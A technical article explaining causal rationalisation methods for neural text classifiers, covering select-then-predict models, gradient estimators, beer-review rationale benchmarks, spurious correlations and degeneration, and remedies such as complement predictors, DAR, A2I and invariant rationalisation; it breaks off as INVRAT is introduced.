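# Causal rationalisation: selecting non-spurious and efficient text explanations for neural classifiers

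## What a rationale is and how a model learns to select one

Causal rationalisation is a group of methods for training text classifiers to explain their own predictions by selecting words from the input. A text classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a product review or a diagnosis for a doctor's note. The network receives the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. It turns the tokens into long lists of numbers and combines these over several layers, and nobody can tell from the numbers why it labelled one review positive and another negative. A rationale is a small subset of the tokens, offered as the explanation. In causal rationalisation, these tokens should determine the label, whereas an ordinary rationale only needs to predict it.

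*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this kind of model. It includes a review of an amber ale in which the reviewer gives five stars for look and four for smell. The review covers the drinker's expectations, the colour and the carbonation before it reaches the aroma, "a nice blend of caramel and happiness bound together". If a classifier reads the whole review and predicts four stars for smell, that phrase is a good explanation. The phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" is a bad one because it describes the look, even though such praise tends to accompany a high smell rating.

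An explanation of this sort can come from a post hoc method or a self-explaining model. A post hoc method probes a classifier after training. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual probes: computing how strongly the output reacts to each word, perturbing the input slightly, or fitting a simple model that imitates the network near one example. A self-explaining model produces the explanation as a step towards its prediction. Rationalisation here means a method of this second kind.

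Researchers want a rationale to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the reasoning the model used, and plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), whose causal method is the main subject of later sections, uses these standard definitions. A rationale can be faithful without being plausible, since a classifier may rely on a word no human would accept as a reason. Self-explaining selection has one clear advantage for faithfulness, which is that a word outside the selection cannot contribute to the prediction, because the part of the model that predicts never receives it. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu and colleagues, 2021) calls this property certification of exclusion.

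### Select, then predict

The model of Lei and colleagues consists of two networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector (their paper says "generator") reads the entire review $x=(x_1,\dots,x_l)$, which has $l$ tokens, and computes a probability $p_t$ of keeping each token. From these probabilities it draws a mask $z=(z_1,\dots,z_l)$, where $z_t=1$ keeps token $t$ and $z_t=0$ blanks it out. Multiplying text and mask position by position gives the rationale, $z\odot x$. The predictor (their "encoder") receives only the rationale and estimates the rating.

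Both networks in the 2016 paper are recurrent, meaning they process the text word by word and keep a running summary. The selector has two versions. The simpler one decides whether to select each token independently of its other choices, given the text. The other uses its earlier choices when making later ones, so it can learn to select the rest of a phrase it has started.

Nobody shows the selector which words are right. The training data contain only reviews and ratings, and the selector has to learn from the following cost, where $f$ is the predictor and $y$ the true rating:

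$$\text{cost}(z,x,y)=\lVert f(z\odot x)-y\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t |z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

The squared difference penalises wrong predictions, the $\lambda_1$ term penalises each kept word, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalises each switch between keeping and dropping words, which favours phrases over scattered words. Training adjusts both networks together to minimise the expected loss over the masks that the selector draws.

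For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_1$, the penalty per selected word, between 0.0002 and 0.0004, and $\lambda_2$, the penalty per edge, at twice that. With $\lambda_1=0.0003$, a five-word phrase in the middle of a review adds 0.0027 to the loss, 0.0015 for its length and 0.0012 for its two edges. Five isolated words add 0.0075, because they have ten edges, which add 0.0060. The network's mean squared error on full reviews, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.0087. The penalties are therefore of the same order as the error, and selecting a word lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than it adds in penalties.

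Later papers keep this design but change some details. Most predict a class, positive or negative, so they replace the squared error with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Many also replace the penalty per word with a penalty for selecting more or less than a preset share of the text, such as 10 per cent, because this makes methods easier to compare. In each case the aim is to find the rationale of a given length that leaves the least uncertainty about the label, which is called the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion. Praise for an ale's colour can score well on this criterion even when the label is the smell rating, and causal rationalisation is meant to fix this.

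### Passing a gradient through a yes-or-no choice

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program computes how the loss would change if each internal number rose slightly, then moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. A yes-or-no mask gives the selector no useful gradient. If the selector keeps a token whenever $p_t$ exceeds 0.5, raising $p_t$ from 0.30 to 0.31 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, and at 0.5 the mask jumps and has no gradient. Drawing $z_t$ at random does not help, since each draw is still 0 or 1. The average loss over all masks does vary smoothly with the probabilities, but computing it exactly is impractical because a text of $l$ tokens has $2^l$ masks, which is more than $10^{43}$ for the average beer review of about 145 words.

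Lei and colleagues sample instead. They use a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning that often goes by the name REINFORCE, and it rests on one identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(z,x,y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(z,x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters. The right-hand side is an average over masks, so it can be estimated from a few sampled masks. The gradient now passes through the probability of the mask, which is smooth, rather than the mask itself. In effect, each update makes the sampled masks less likely in proportion to their loss, so low-loss masks become more likely relative to high-loss ones. However, the method uses a single number to judge some 145 separate decisions. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) tried the technique in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness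 in Rationale Extraction* and found it quite unstable, with results that varied widely.

They turned to Gumbel-Softmax, which most later work also uses. Take the logarithm of the probability of keeping a token and the logarithm of the probability of dropping it, add to each an independent random number from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), and go with whichever sum is larger. This procedure keeps the token with probability exactly $p_t$, and it moves the randomness out of the selector into noise that does not depend on $\theta$. What remains is to soften "whichever is larger":

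$$\tilde z_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_t-\log(1-p_t)+g_t-g'_t}{\tau}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $g_t$ and $g'_t$ are the two noise terms, and $\tau$ is the temperature. A lower temperature pushes the result closer to 0 or 1. With $p_t=0.7$ and a noise difference of 0.2, a temperature of 1 gives 0.74 and a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.99997. Paranjape and colleagues print a shorter formula with one noise term, but only the version with two keeps a token with probability exactly $p_t$ as the temperature falls to zero. For any fixed noise, the result varies smoothly with $p_t$, so ordinary gradient descent works again.

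However, a mask value of 0.74 lets a weakened copy of the token through, so the mask no longer guarantees that unselected tokens have no effect on the prediction. Chang and colleagues address this problem with a straight-through gradient. The program rounds the mask to zeros and ones when it computes the prediction, but ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient.

The choice of technique affects how closely a model's selections match human annotations. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) compares techniques on beer reviews, taking most of the figures from earlier work by Guerreiro and Martins. It scores overlap with human annotations from 0 to 1, over five training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Among the versions that favour contiguous selections, policy gradients averaged 0.35, with runs between 0.18 and 0.42, and Gumbel-Softmax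 averaged 0.42 with hardly any spread. HardKuma, which draws mask values from a continuous distribution that can land exactly on 0 or 1, averaged 0.37, but its runs ranged from 0.00 to 0.90, so a single training run of a rationale model is weak evidence of how well its technique works.

### The beer reviews and rationale F1

The ale review comes from a corpus of about 1.5 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, which McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky used in 2012 and which has been the standard test for rationales ever since. Reviewers rate appearance, smell, palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), taste and overall impression from 0 to 5 stars, with fractions allowed. For 994 reviews, the corpus also records which aspect each sentence is about. Researchers score rationales against these human annotations. Because the annotations apply to whole sentences, every word of a smell sentence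 counts as correct for smell, including "is" and "an".

In the earlier ale example, the sentence about smell has 19 words, from "aroma" to "together". Suppose a selector keeps eight words, "a nice blend of caramel" from that sentence and "a very pleasant" from the description of the colour.

- Precision, the share of kept words that are correct, is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent.
- Recall, the share of correct words that the selector kept, is 5/19, or 26.3 per cent.
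- Rationale F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 5 / (8 + 19), or 37.0 per cent.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two, so a selector cannot get a good F1 from high precision alone. This limits the F1 of a short rationale, even when every word in it is correct. The nine-word phrase about caramel and happiness, which most people would call a perfect rationale, has a precision of 100 per cent but a recall of 47.4 per cent, so its F1 is only 64.3 per cent.

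Lei and colleagues reported precision but not recall. They compared their model with a support vector machine and an attention network. The support vector machine, an older linear classifier, used single words and word pairs. The attention network gave every word a graded weight and excluded none. All three selected 13 or 14 per cent of the text for appearance and 7 per cent each for smell and palate. The table also includes Chang and colleagues' later rerun of the 2016 model, which selected 10 to 12 per cent.

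| Per cent | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, precision | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention network, precision | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues, precision | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Rerun by Chang and colleagues, precision | 72.0 | 70.5 | 53.1 |
| Same rerun, recall | 46.1 | 48.3 | 42.8 |
| Same rerun, F1 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 47.5 |

The drop from 95.1 to 70.5 for smell partly reflects differences in how the two teams prepared their data. Chang and colleagues reduced the ratings to two classes, which they say makes rationalisation harder, and they warn against comparing their figures with the originals. In the 2016 work, Lei and colleagues expected the correlation between ratings of different aspects, which averaged 63.5 per cent and reached 79.1, to confuse the model. They therefore predicted each aspect's rating from the other four by linear regression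 and kept the reviews where that prediction was worst, some 80,000 to 90,000 per aspect. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall score was above 50 per cent even in the filtered reviews. Since the filtering removed much of the spurious correlation before training, the 95 per cent result is weak evidence of how the model would perform with the correlation left in.

Later papers call the model RNP, after the title of the 2016 paper, and the RNP figures in recent comparisons nearly always come from reruns with class labels and a preset share of words. That preset share also limits the F1 a selector can reach. The share selected, the precision and the recall in the rerun imply that the smell sentences make up roughly 16 per cent of the text. A selector restricted to 10.7 per cent could then reach an F1 of about 81 at best, which makes the 57.3 in the table look less poor.

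### Three later designs: VIB, A2R and FR

RNP can also fail in a way that is separate from spurious correlation. Its selector reads the whole text and can pass the answer to the predictor in code. In the extreme case that Chang and colleagues describe, the selector keeps one comma when the review is negative and one full stop when it is positive, and the predictor is right every time. The literature calls this degeneration, and it does happen. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a review in which the drinker complains of stale cereal grains in the smell. RNP selected a single hyphen and correctly predicted "negative". The architecture guarantees only that the rationale is faithful to the predictor, which here used nothing but the hyphen. The explanation is still worthless, because the selector did the classifying.

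Causal methods often have to prove themselves against three successors of RNP. The first, VIB (for variational information bottleneck), is the model of Paranjape and colleagues. It treats the rationale as a narrow channel that should carry as much as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the text. In the loss, a prior $\pi$ takes the place of the charge per word:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y\mid z\odot x)\big]+\beta\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi\big)$$

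Here $q$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the true label, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selector's keep-probability for item $j$ differs from $\pi$. With $\pi=0.1$, the divergence is 0 for a keep-probability of 0.1 and 1.76 for one of 0.9, so the selector can be confident about only a few items. Unlike a plain penalty per word, the prior does not keep pushing towards an empty selection once the selection is below the target length. On the beer reviews, the token F1 was 53.1 with this prior, 28.6 with a plain length penalty and 49.3 with a penalty that switches off at the target. A model with no penalty reached 48.2, so the bottleneck contributes about five points on this corpus. The original method masks whole sentences and was also tested on five tasks from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for rationale models by DeYoung and colleagues.

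A2R, by Yu and colleagues, addresses what they call interlocking, in which the selector and predictor get stuck on a poor choice of text. In a text of two sentences where the first is more informative, the selector may start out choosing the second. The predictor then adapts to the second sentence and does badly on the first, which it never receives, so switching would raise the loss and the selector stays where it is. In their numerical example, both networks lose 1 if they settle on the better sentence and 2 if they settle on the worse, but from the worse one a switch by the selector alone raises the loss to 10, and a switch by the predictor alone raises it to 20. This happens because the expected loss for any fixed predictor is linear in the selection probabilities. The minimum over all predictors is therefore concave, and its own minima lie at the corners, where the selector always makes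 the same choice. A2R adds a second predictor that receives every token, weighted by its selection probability. Under certain assumptions, this predictor's loss landscape is convex and so has no poor local minima. Training improves both predictors and shrinks the gap between their outputs, and afterwards only the original predictor, which receives just the selected text, remains in use. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R handles one aspect at a time, cannot guarantee an escape from interlocking and adds a parameter to tune. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) argue that the other remedies also only reduce the problem, and they train the two networks separately by a genetic search.

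Liu and colleagues found that the predictor in RNP learns faster than the selector and so fits itself to poor early selections. RNP gave its best rationales when they cut the predictor's learning rate to about a fifth of the selector's. In their method, folded rationalisation (FR), the selector and predictor share one encoder, the part of a network that turns words into numbers, and each has only a small output layer of its own. On the cereal-grain review FR selects the words about the stale smell, and in their tests it improves F1 over earlier methods by up to 10.3 per cent. They also prove that at the exact optimum of the loss the shared encoder represents all uninformative selections alike, so a hyphen can no longer encode the label. The proof describes the end of training, but the problem arises early, so the case for FR depends more on the experiments. The proof also counts a selection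 as uninformative only if it is statistically unrelated to the label regardless of which other words are already known. Praise for an ale's colour usually does not meet that definition, so the proof does not rule out selecting words that merely accompany a good smell rating.

### Terms from causal inference

Explaining what is wrong with such words requires distinguishing correlation from causation. A confounder is a factor that influences two other things and so makes them vary together. For example, a drinker who enjoys a beer overall will praise its colour and also rate its smell higher. Praise for colour then correlates with smell ratings across the corpus, although neither causes the other.

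An intervention sets one thing to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. If we insert a sentence praising the colour into a review, there is no reason for the smell rating to change, even though observation will show above-average smell ratings among reviews that already praise the colour. A potential outcome is the value the label would take under a given intervention. Each review has one for every possible intervention, but the data contain only the one that corresponds to what actually happened. The others are counterfactual, and estimating them requires assumptions.

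A structural causal model writes such assumptions down. It consists of a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and an equation for each variable. Zhang and colleagues propose three equations for rationalisation:

$$X=f(N_X),\qquad Z=g(X,N_Z),\qquad Y=h(Z\odot X,\,N_Y)$$

Capital letters mark quantities that vary from case to case, and $f$ has a different meaning here than it did earlier. The text $X$ arises from background factors $N_X$. The mask $Z$ depends on the text and some noise, and the label $Y$ depends on the kept words and some noise. The functions $g$ and $h$ represent a true selector and a true predictor, which the networks are trained to approximate. Zhang and colleagues motivate the model with a person who marks the informative passages of a review, reviews the marks and then chooses the label. This account suits a hired annotator better than it suits BeerAdvocate,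 where the same drinker wrote the text and gave the rating, and both result from the experience of drinking the beer.

The model also defines an intervention as setting the mask while leaving the text unchanged. $Y(Z=z)$ denotes the label that would result under the mask $z$, and $Y(Z_j=z_j)$ denotes the label that would result from setting only the choice for token $j$ and holding the rest of the mask fixed. For the ale, with its smell rating reduced to good or bad, one can ask whether the label would flip if the mask dropped "caramel" and the rest of the mask stayed the same.

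## Why an accurate rationale can still be spurious

No step in ordinary training establishes whether the label would flip if the mask dropped "caramel". The program measures only how well the selected words predict the labels that the data already contain. With $R=Z\odot X$ for the rationale and $\mathcal S$ for the masks that respect the limits on length and fragmentation, the MMI criterion is

$$\max_{Z\in\mathcal S} I(Y;R),\qquad\text{where } I(Y;R)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid R)$$

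The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone reads the text, and $H(Y\mid R)$ measures the average uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale $R$. A label that is positive half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. A rationale that always determined the label would leave 0 bits, so its mutual information with the label would be 1 bit.

Nobody can compute these entropies for real reviews, so the predictor's cross-entropy loss stands in for $H(Y\mid R)$. The loss equals that entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the predictor's, which is zero only when the two match. A low loss means that the selected words predict the label well, but they can do so without determining it. This can happen because the data contain a misleading correlation, because the selector and predictor learn a code for the label, or because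 the selection creates a correlation absent from the data.

### Correlations in the data

In *Invariant Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use three yes-or-no features to show that the criterion can completely fail to separate the causes of a label from features that are merely correlated with it. $Y$ is a good or bad smell rating, and $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ record whether the sentences about smell, overall impression and palate, respectively, are favourable.

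- $X_1$ is favourable in half the reviews, and $Y$ agrees with it with probability 0.9.
- $X_2$ agrees with $Y$ with probability 0.9.
- $X_3$ agrees with $X_1$ and $X_2$ when those two match, and otherwise a coin toss decides it.

So $X_1$ influences the label, the label influences $X_2$, and $X_3$ has no direct connection with the label, but all three predict it equally well. For $X_1$ this is true by construction, and for $X_2$ it follows from Bayes' rule, since good and bad ratings are equally common. For $X_3$, consider 500 reviews with a good smell rating. Of these, 405 have favourable sentences about both smell and overall impression, 5 have two unfavourable ones, and 90 have one of each. The coin makes the palate sentence favourable in 45 of those 90, which together with the 405 gives 450 of 500, or 90 per cent. By symmetry, the proportion is the same for bad ratings.

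Each sentence therefore has a mutual information of 0.53 bits with the label, so the criterion does not favour the one about smell. More reviews of the same kind would not help, because the tie is in the probabilities themselves. Allowing a second sentence makes matters worse. The smell and overall sentences together have 0.74 bits, so the spurious one becomes part of a better-scoring selection, even though the best achievable accuracy stays at 90 per cent. Breaking the tie requires something else, such as a second set of reviews with a different share of good smells, or a different criterion such as MCD (minimum conditional dependence), which uses a single dataset.

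Chang and colleagues illustrate the three features with a review of a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer. The smell passage mentions funk, grass and lemon peel, the palate passage begins "similar to the aroma", and the overall verdict is again funky and earthy. One can dispute the arrow from the smell sentence to the rating, since the drinker smelled the beer before writing either. But the tie does not depend on that arrow, because the criterion uses only the joint probabilities, not the direction of influence.

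Trained models do select such features. Chang and colleagues put a comma or a full stop at the start of IMDB film reviews. The mark matched the label in 90 per cent of one half of the training reviews and 70 per cent of the other. They reversed the pattern in the test reviews, where the mark matched only 10 or 30 per cent of the time. RNP, the original select-then-predict model, selected the planted mark in 78.2 per cent of test reviews. It was 72.3 per cent accurate on those reviews, compared with 78.9 per cent on validation reviews where the mark carried no information.

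They also trained RNP on beer reviews without the filtering that Lei and colleagues had used, taking the half of the reviews in which the other ratings best predict the target rating. RNP had to select 20 consecutive words from each review. It classified appearance with 77.7 per cent accuracy on held-out reviews, but only 13.5 per cent of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance. Such sentences make up about 18 per cent of a review, so random words would have scored better. On the filtered reviews, the 2019 rerun had a precision of 72.0 per cent for the same aspect. The smaller training set of 10,000 reviews and the requirement that the words be consecutive may explain part of that gap, but the result suggests that much of RNP's precision on the filtered reviews came from the filtering.

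### A code between selector and predictor

Degeneration, in which the selector signals the label through trivial tokens such as a hyphen, can occur even when those tokens don't correlate with the label in the data. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a selector that keeps only the first word of a negative text and only the last word of a positive one. A predictor can decode the label perfectly from this rationale, so it scores as well as any rationale can on the MMI criterion. Every text has a first and a last word, so their presence doesn't indicate the label. All the information comes from which of the two the selector chooses, and that choice depends on the rest of the text.

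Such a code can also look like an explanation. Yu and colleagues trained RNP on passages about appearance only, with a tight limit on the number of words it could select, and found that it tended to select colours. From a favourable passage it selected "dark-brown/black color" but not "huge tan head" or "thick lacing". Because most of these passages open with the colour, Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector used some colour words to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. RNP's accuracy was 76.4 per cent, against 82.3 for a classifier given the full passage. This gap is consistent with a code that works on the training reviews but carries over badly to new ones. However, colour is part of a beer's appearance, so this case is less clear-cut than the hyphen.

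Their remedy adds a third network, the complement predictor, which predicts the label from the words that the selector leaves out. If $\mathcal L_p$ is the predictor's loss on the rationale, $\mathcal L_c$ the complement predictor's loss on the remainder and $h$ a margin, the selector incurs an extra penalty of

$$\mathcal L_g=\max\{\mathcal L_p-\mathcal L_c+h,\;0\}$$

The penalty is zero when the remainder predicts the label worse than the rationale by at least $h$. Under the first-word, last-word code, the remainder contains nearly the whole review, so the complement predictor does well and the penalty is high. The selector can lower the penalty only by moving the informative words into the rationale.

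Yu and colleagues also built a selector that receives the label predicted by a separate full-text classifier. They meant this to improve accuracy, but it also makes degeneration easier, because the selector already has the predicted label when it chooses words. The table gives results for appearance with about 20 per cent of the words selected. A classifier given the full text reached 87.59 per cent.

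| Per cent | Accuracy | Recall of annotated words |
|---|---|---|
| RNP | 83.88 | 79.98 |
| RNP with complement predictor | 84.25 | 85.16 |
| Selector with predicted label | 87.50 | 59.63 |
| Same, with complement predictor | 86.86 | 79.40 |

Giving the selector the predicted label raised accuracy almost to the full-text level but lowered recall by 20 points. Adding the complement predictor restored nearly all of the recall and reduced accuracy by less than a point. On the appearance-only passages, the words that the label-aware selector discarded still predicted the label with 85.8 per cent accuracy, close to the 87.1 per cent for the full passage. Training with the complement predictor reduced that figure to 73.6 per cent. Yu and colleagues also had two people guess the label from the discarded words. They were right 63.5 per cent of the time for RNP and 58.0 per cent for the label-aware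 selector with the complement predictor, where chance is about 50 per cent.

The complement predictor does not guard against spurious correlations in the data, and it can make their effect worse, because it pushes every predictive word into the rationale, spurious or not. Chang and colleagues left it out of their IMDB comparison because any planted comma outside the rationale would reveal the label. Yu and colleagues report a similar case from a task where the model has to name the relation between two marked words. In a sentence about working for a software company to pay off college loans, the marked words "software" and "company" would have been enough, but their model also selected "working" and "loans", which they attribute to a bias in the dataset.

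*Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looks for codes by giving the trained predictor the full text. The full text contains everything in the rationale, so $H(Y\mid X)\le H(Y\mid R)$, and a predictor that has learned what the words mean should predict at least as well from it. RNP's predictor often did worse. On hotel reviews it predicted well from the rationales, but when given full reviews it labelled every one negative for cleanliness and recognised only 1 per cent of the positive ones for service. Liu and colleagues call this mismatch rationale shift. Some of the mismatch could be due to unfamiliar input, because the predictor had trained on about a tenth of each review.

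Their method, discriminatively aligned rationalisation (DAR), begins by training a classifier $f_T$ on full reviews and then freezing it. The selector and the usual predictor $f_P$ train together on the loss

$$H_c\big(Y,f_P(R)\big)+H_c\big(Y,f_T(R)\big)+\Omega(Z)$$

where $H_c$ is cross-entropy and $\Omega$ contains the penalties for length and fragmentation. The frozen classifier cannot adapt to the selector, so it cannot learn a code. In full reviews a hyphen is no guide to the smell rating. A lone hyphen should therefore leave the classifier at about even odds, which costs 0.69, while a phrase about stale cereal grains should cost much less. DAR's predictor never trains on full reviews either, yet it classifies them well in most cases, so unfamiliar input cannot be the whole reason for RNP's failure.

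In the most informative test, Liu and colleagues deliberately taught the selector to signal a review's label through its first token. Before joint training on the palate reviews, they trained the selector to keep that token in positive reviews and drop it from negative ones, stopping once its accuracy passed a set threshold.

| Threshold, per cent | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | DAR accuracy | DAR F1 |
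|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 87.2 | 43.9 | 83.1 | 55.7 |
| 65 | 83.9 | 42.7 | 82.9 | 53.6 |
| 70 | 84.1 | 10.8 | 79.1 | 51.2 |
| 75 | 87.6 | 8.8 | 78.6 | 49.7 |

RNP's most accurate run has its worst rationales. Without human annotations, one has to choose among these models by accuracy, and would pick the one whose selections overlap least with what people marked. DAR lost some accuracy but kept most of its F1. It also did better than RNP and A2R in a test from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. The test starts with a bad predictor, trained for 20 passes on only the first sentence of each review, which is usually about appearance. On palate, DAR still reached an F1 of 59.8, while RNP and A2R both ended at 0.6.

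Without any sabotage, DAR's F1 on the beer reviews was 79.8 for appearance, 74.4 for smell and 66.6 for palate, against 72.8, 65.9 and 51.0 for RNP. The gap was much wider when Liu and colleagues replaced the recurrent networks with BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. For appearance, RNP's accuracy rose to 92.1 per cent but its F1 dropped to 20.5, while DAR had an accuracy of 89.9 per cent and an F1 of 72.8. They suggest that a powerful predictor picks up very faint signals in the selection, but write that the problem with pretrained models remains mysterious.

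All these runs used one random seed, though Liu and colleagues favoured the methods they reran by reporting each one's best test F1. A more serious limitation is that DAR avoided spurious correlations here only because the beer reviews had gone through Lei and colleagues' filter. A classifier trained on full, unfiltered reviews learns that praise for the colour goes with a good smell rating, and once frozen it would not penalise a rationale made of such praise.

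### Correlations that the selector creates

Where does a code come from if nobody plants it? Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace it to a mistake about which data the predictor learns from. Take 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all of which contain both a comma and a full stop. Neither mark says anything about the label. Suppose that an untrained selector happens to keep a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and a comma in the rest. Among the selections with a full stop, 60 per cent are now positive. If $T$ is the trivial pattern and $g$ the selector, then

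$$P(Y\mid T)=P(Y)\quad\text{but}\quad P(Y\mid T,g)\neq P(Y)$$

The predictor trains on the selected text, so it learns to favour "positive" when it receives a full stop. Selecting a full stop in another positive review then lowers the loss, and each update strengthens the initially accidental correlation. Liu and colleagues see degeneration as one result of this process. Because this correlation arises during training, cleaning the data, as Lei and colleagues did, does not prevent it.

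Using reviews of beer aroma (the Beer-Aroma dataset), Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to keep 10 per cent of the words, with no reward for helping the prediction. They then trained a predictor on these essentially random selections. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy, close to that of a classifier trained on the full text. The full-text classifier was only about 58 per cent accurate on the same selections. They conclude that the selected words contained little real sentiment and that the predictor had learned to use trivial patterns.

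The experiment establishes that a predictor can reach a very low training loss on words that explain nothing. Since the selector learns from that loss, it gets little signal to choose different words. But the accuracy figures show less than they may seem to. The 95 per cent is accuracy on the training reviews and did not carry over to the validation set, so much of it could be memorisation of some 30,000 examples. The 58 per cent may underestimate how much random words reveal, because the full-text classifier had never trained on fragments. In the 2019 experiments of Yu and colleagues, a predictor trained on a random 10 per cent of the words reached 65.7 per cent for appearance.

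The proposed remedy, A2I (attack to inspection and instruction), adds an attacker, a second selector with the opposite aim. For each review it searches for words $R_A$ that make the current predictor give the wrong label. The predictor then trains to give even odds on whatever the attacker found, in addition to its usual task:

$$\text{attacker: } \min H_c\big(1-Y,\,f_P(R_A)\big)\qquad \text{predictor: add } H_c\big((\tfrac12,\tfrac12),\,f_P(R_A)\big)$$

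The two steps alternate. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to find a full stop in a negative review, which is easy. But if the predictor relies on genuine praise, the attacker will find none in a thoroughly negative review.

Many reviews mix praise and complaint, however, and there the attacker will find genuine praise in a negative review and the predictor will learn to discount it. Liu and colleagues calculate how far this can go. If a phrase of praise occurs in a share $P_1$ of the positive reviews and a share $P_2$ of the negative ones, the predictor's confidence that it means "positive" settles at

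$$1-\frac{P_2}{2(P_1+P_2)}$$

This confidence is 0.75 when the phrase is equally common in both classes and 0.875 when it is three times as common in positive reviews, so real praise still counts as evidence of a positive review. But a full stop is also equally common in both classes, so if the selector keeps it only in positive reviews, confidence again settles at 0.75. The correction would then penalise this code without eliminating it. At 0.75, each positive review adds 0.29 to the cross-entropy loss, while praise that never occurs in negative reviews can reach full confidence and add nothing, so the selector can lower the loss by switching to such praise.

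The attacker often succeeded against plain RNP, but after the correction it succeeded only about half the time, the rate expected by chance. Some of those successes probably had nothing to do with punctuation. If a review criticises the smell and praises the taste, the attacker can select the praise for the taste. Liu and colleagues welcome this because the predictor then learns to treat other aspects as neutral. Their gains may therefore come partly from fixing the more familiar error of judging one aspect by text about another.

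Adding A2I to RNP raised rationale F1 in all nine combinations of three beer aspects and three rationale lengths, by 0.9 to 9.0 points (4.4 on average). The largest gain was for appearance at 10 per cent of the words, from 48.8 to 57.8. Adding A2I to FR, which was already better protected against degeneration, raised F1 by 1.8 to 6.9 points (3.0 on average). On hotel reviews, the gain over RNP reached 13.6 points for service, but the gain over FR was between 0.2 and 2.9. All the text results come from a single random seed. Every comparison favours A2I, which gives some reassurance about the direction of the effect but less about its size. Liu and colleagues averaged results over five seeds for small artificial graphs, where the task is to select nodes instead of words. On one of the two graph datasets, adding A2I raised RNP's F1 from 36.4 to 40.0, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.5.

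### Misreporting a model, or reporting a bad one

The hyphen and the praise for an ale's colour are both poor explanations of a smell rating, but for different reasons. An explanation can misrepresent the model, or it can accurately show that the model relies on the wrong words.

The hyphen is a faithful explanation of the predictor alone, but not of the selector and predictor together, because it hides the selector's part in the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), call this a dominant selector, one that implicitly makes the decision and then manipulates the predictor towards it. They illustrate it with a review that calls a book holder sturdy but a little too expensive, and compare the highlights of two imaginary models. They argue that the highlight that is easier to understand is far less useful, because the selector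 has already made hidden decisions about what matters. The complement predictor, DAR and A2I address this problem by testing the selector and predictor with something outside the pair: the discarded words, a frozen classifier and an attacker, respectively.

Praise for a beer's colour can be a faithful rationale for its predicted smell rating. The model has learned from the data that such praise goes with good smell ratings, and the rationale accurately shows that the model relies on it. This is useful to know, because the model may give a good smell rating to a beer that looks good but has no smell. Replacing the colour phrase with the smell sentence in the displayed explanation, without changing the model, would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful. The model itself has to stop relying on the colour. The three sentences that each predict the rating with probability 0.9 show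 that training the model to predict the same data better will not achieve this.

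## Removing spurious words with several environments or rewritten texts

Chang and colleagues break the tie between the sentence about an ale's smell and the sentence about its overall impression by adding a second set of reviews in which the correlations have a different strength. They call each set an environment. The term comes from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a general training method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. Other researchers keep one dataset and rewrite its texts, or use a formula from causal inference to try to cancel the influence of a confounder.

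### The same prediction in every environment

Invariant rationalisation (INVRAT), the method of Chang and colleagues, adds one constraint to the MMI criterion:

$$\max_{Z\in\mathcal S} I(Y;R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Y\perp E\mid R$$

Here $E$ is the environment a review comes from, and $\perp$ means statistical independence. Once the rationale is known, learning the environment must not change the probability of the label.

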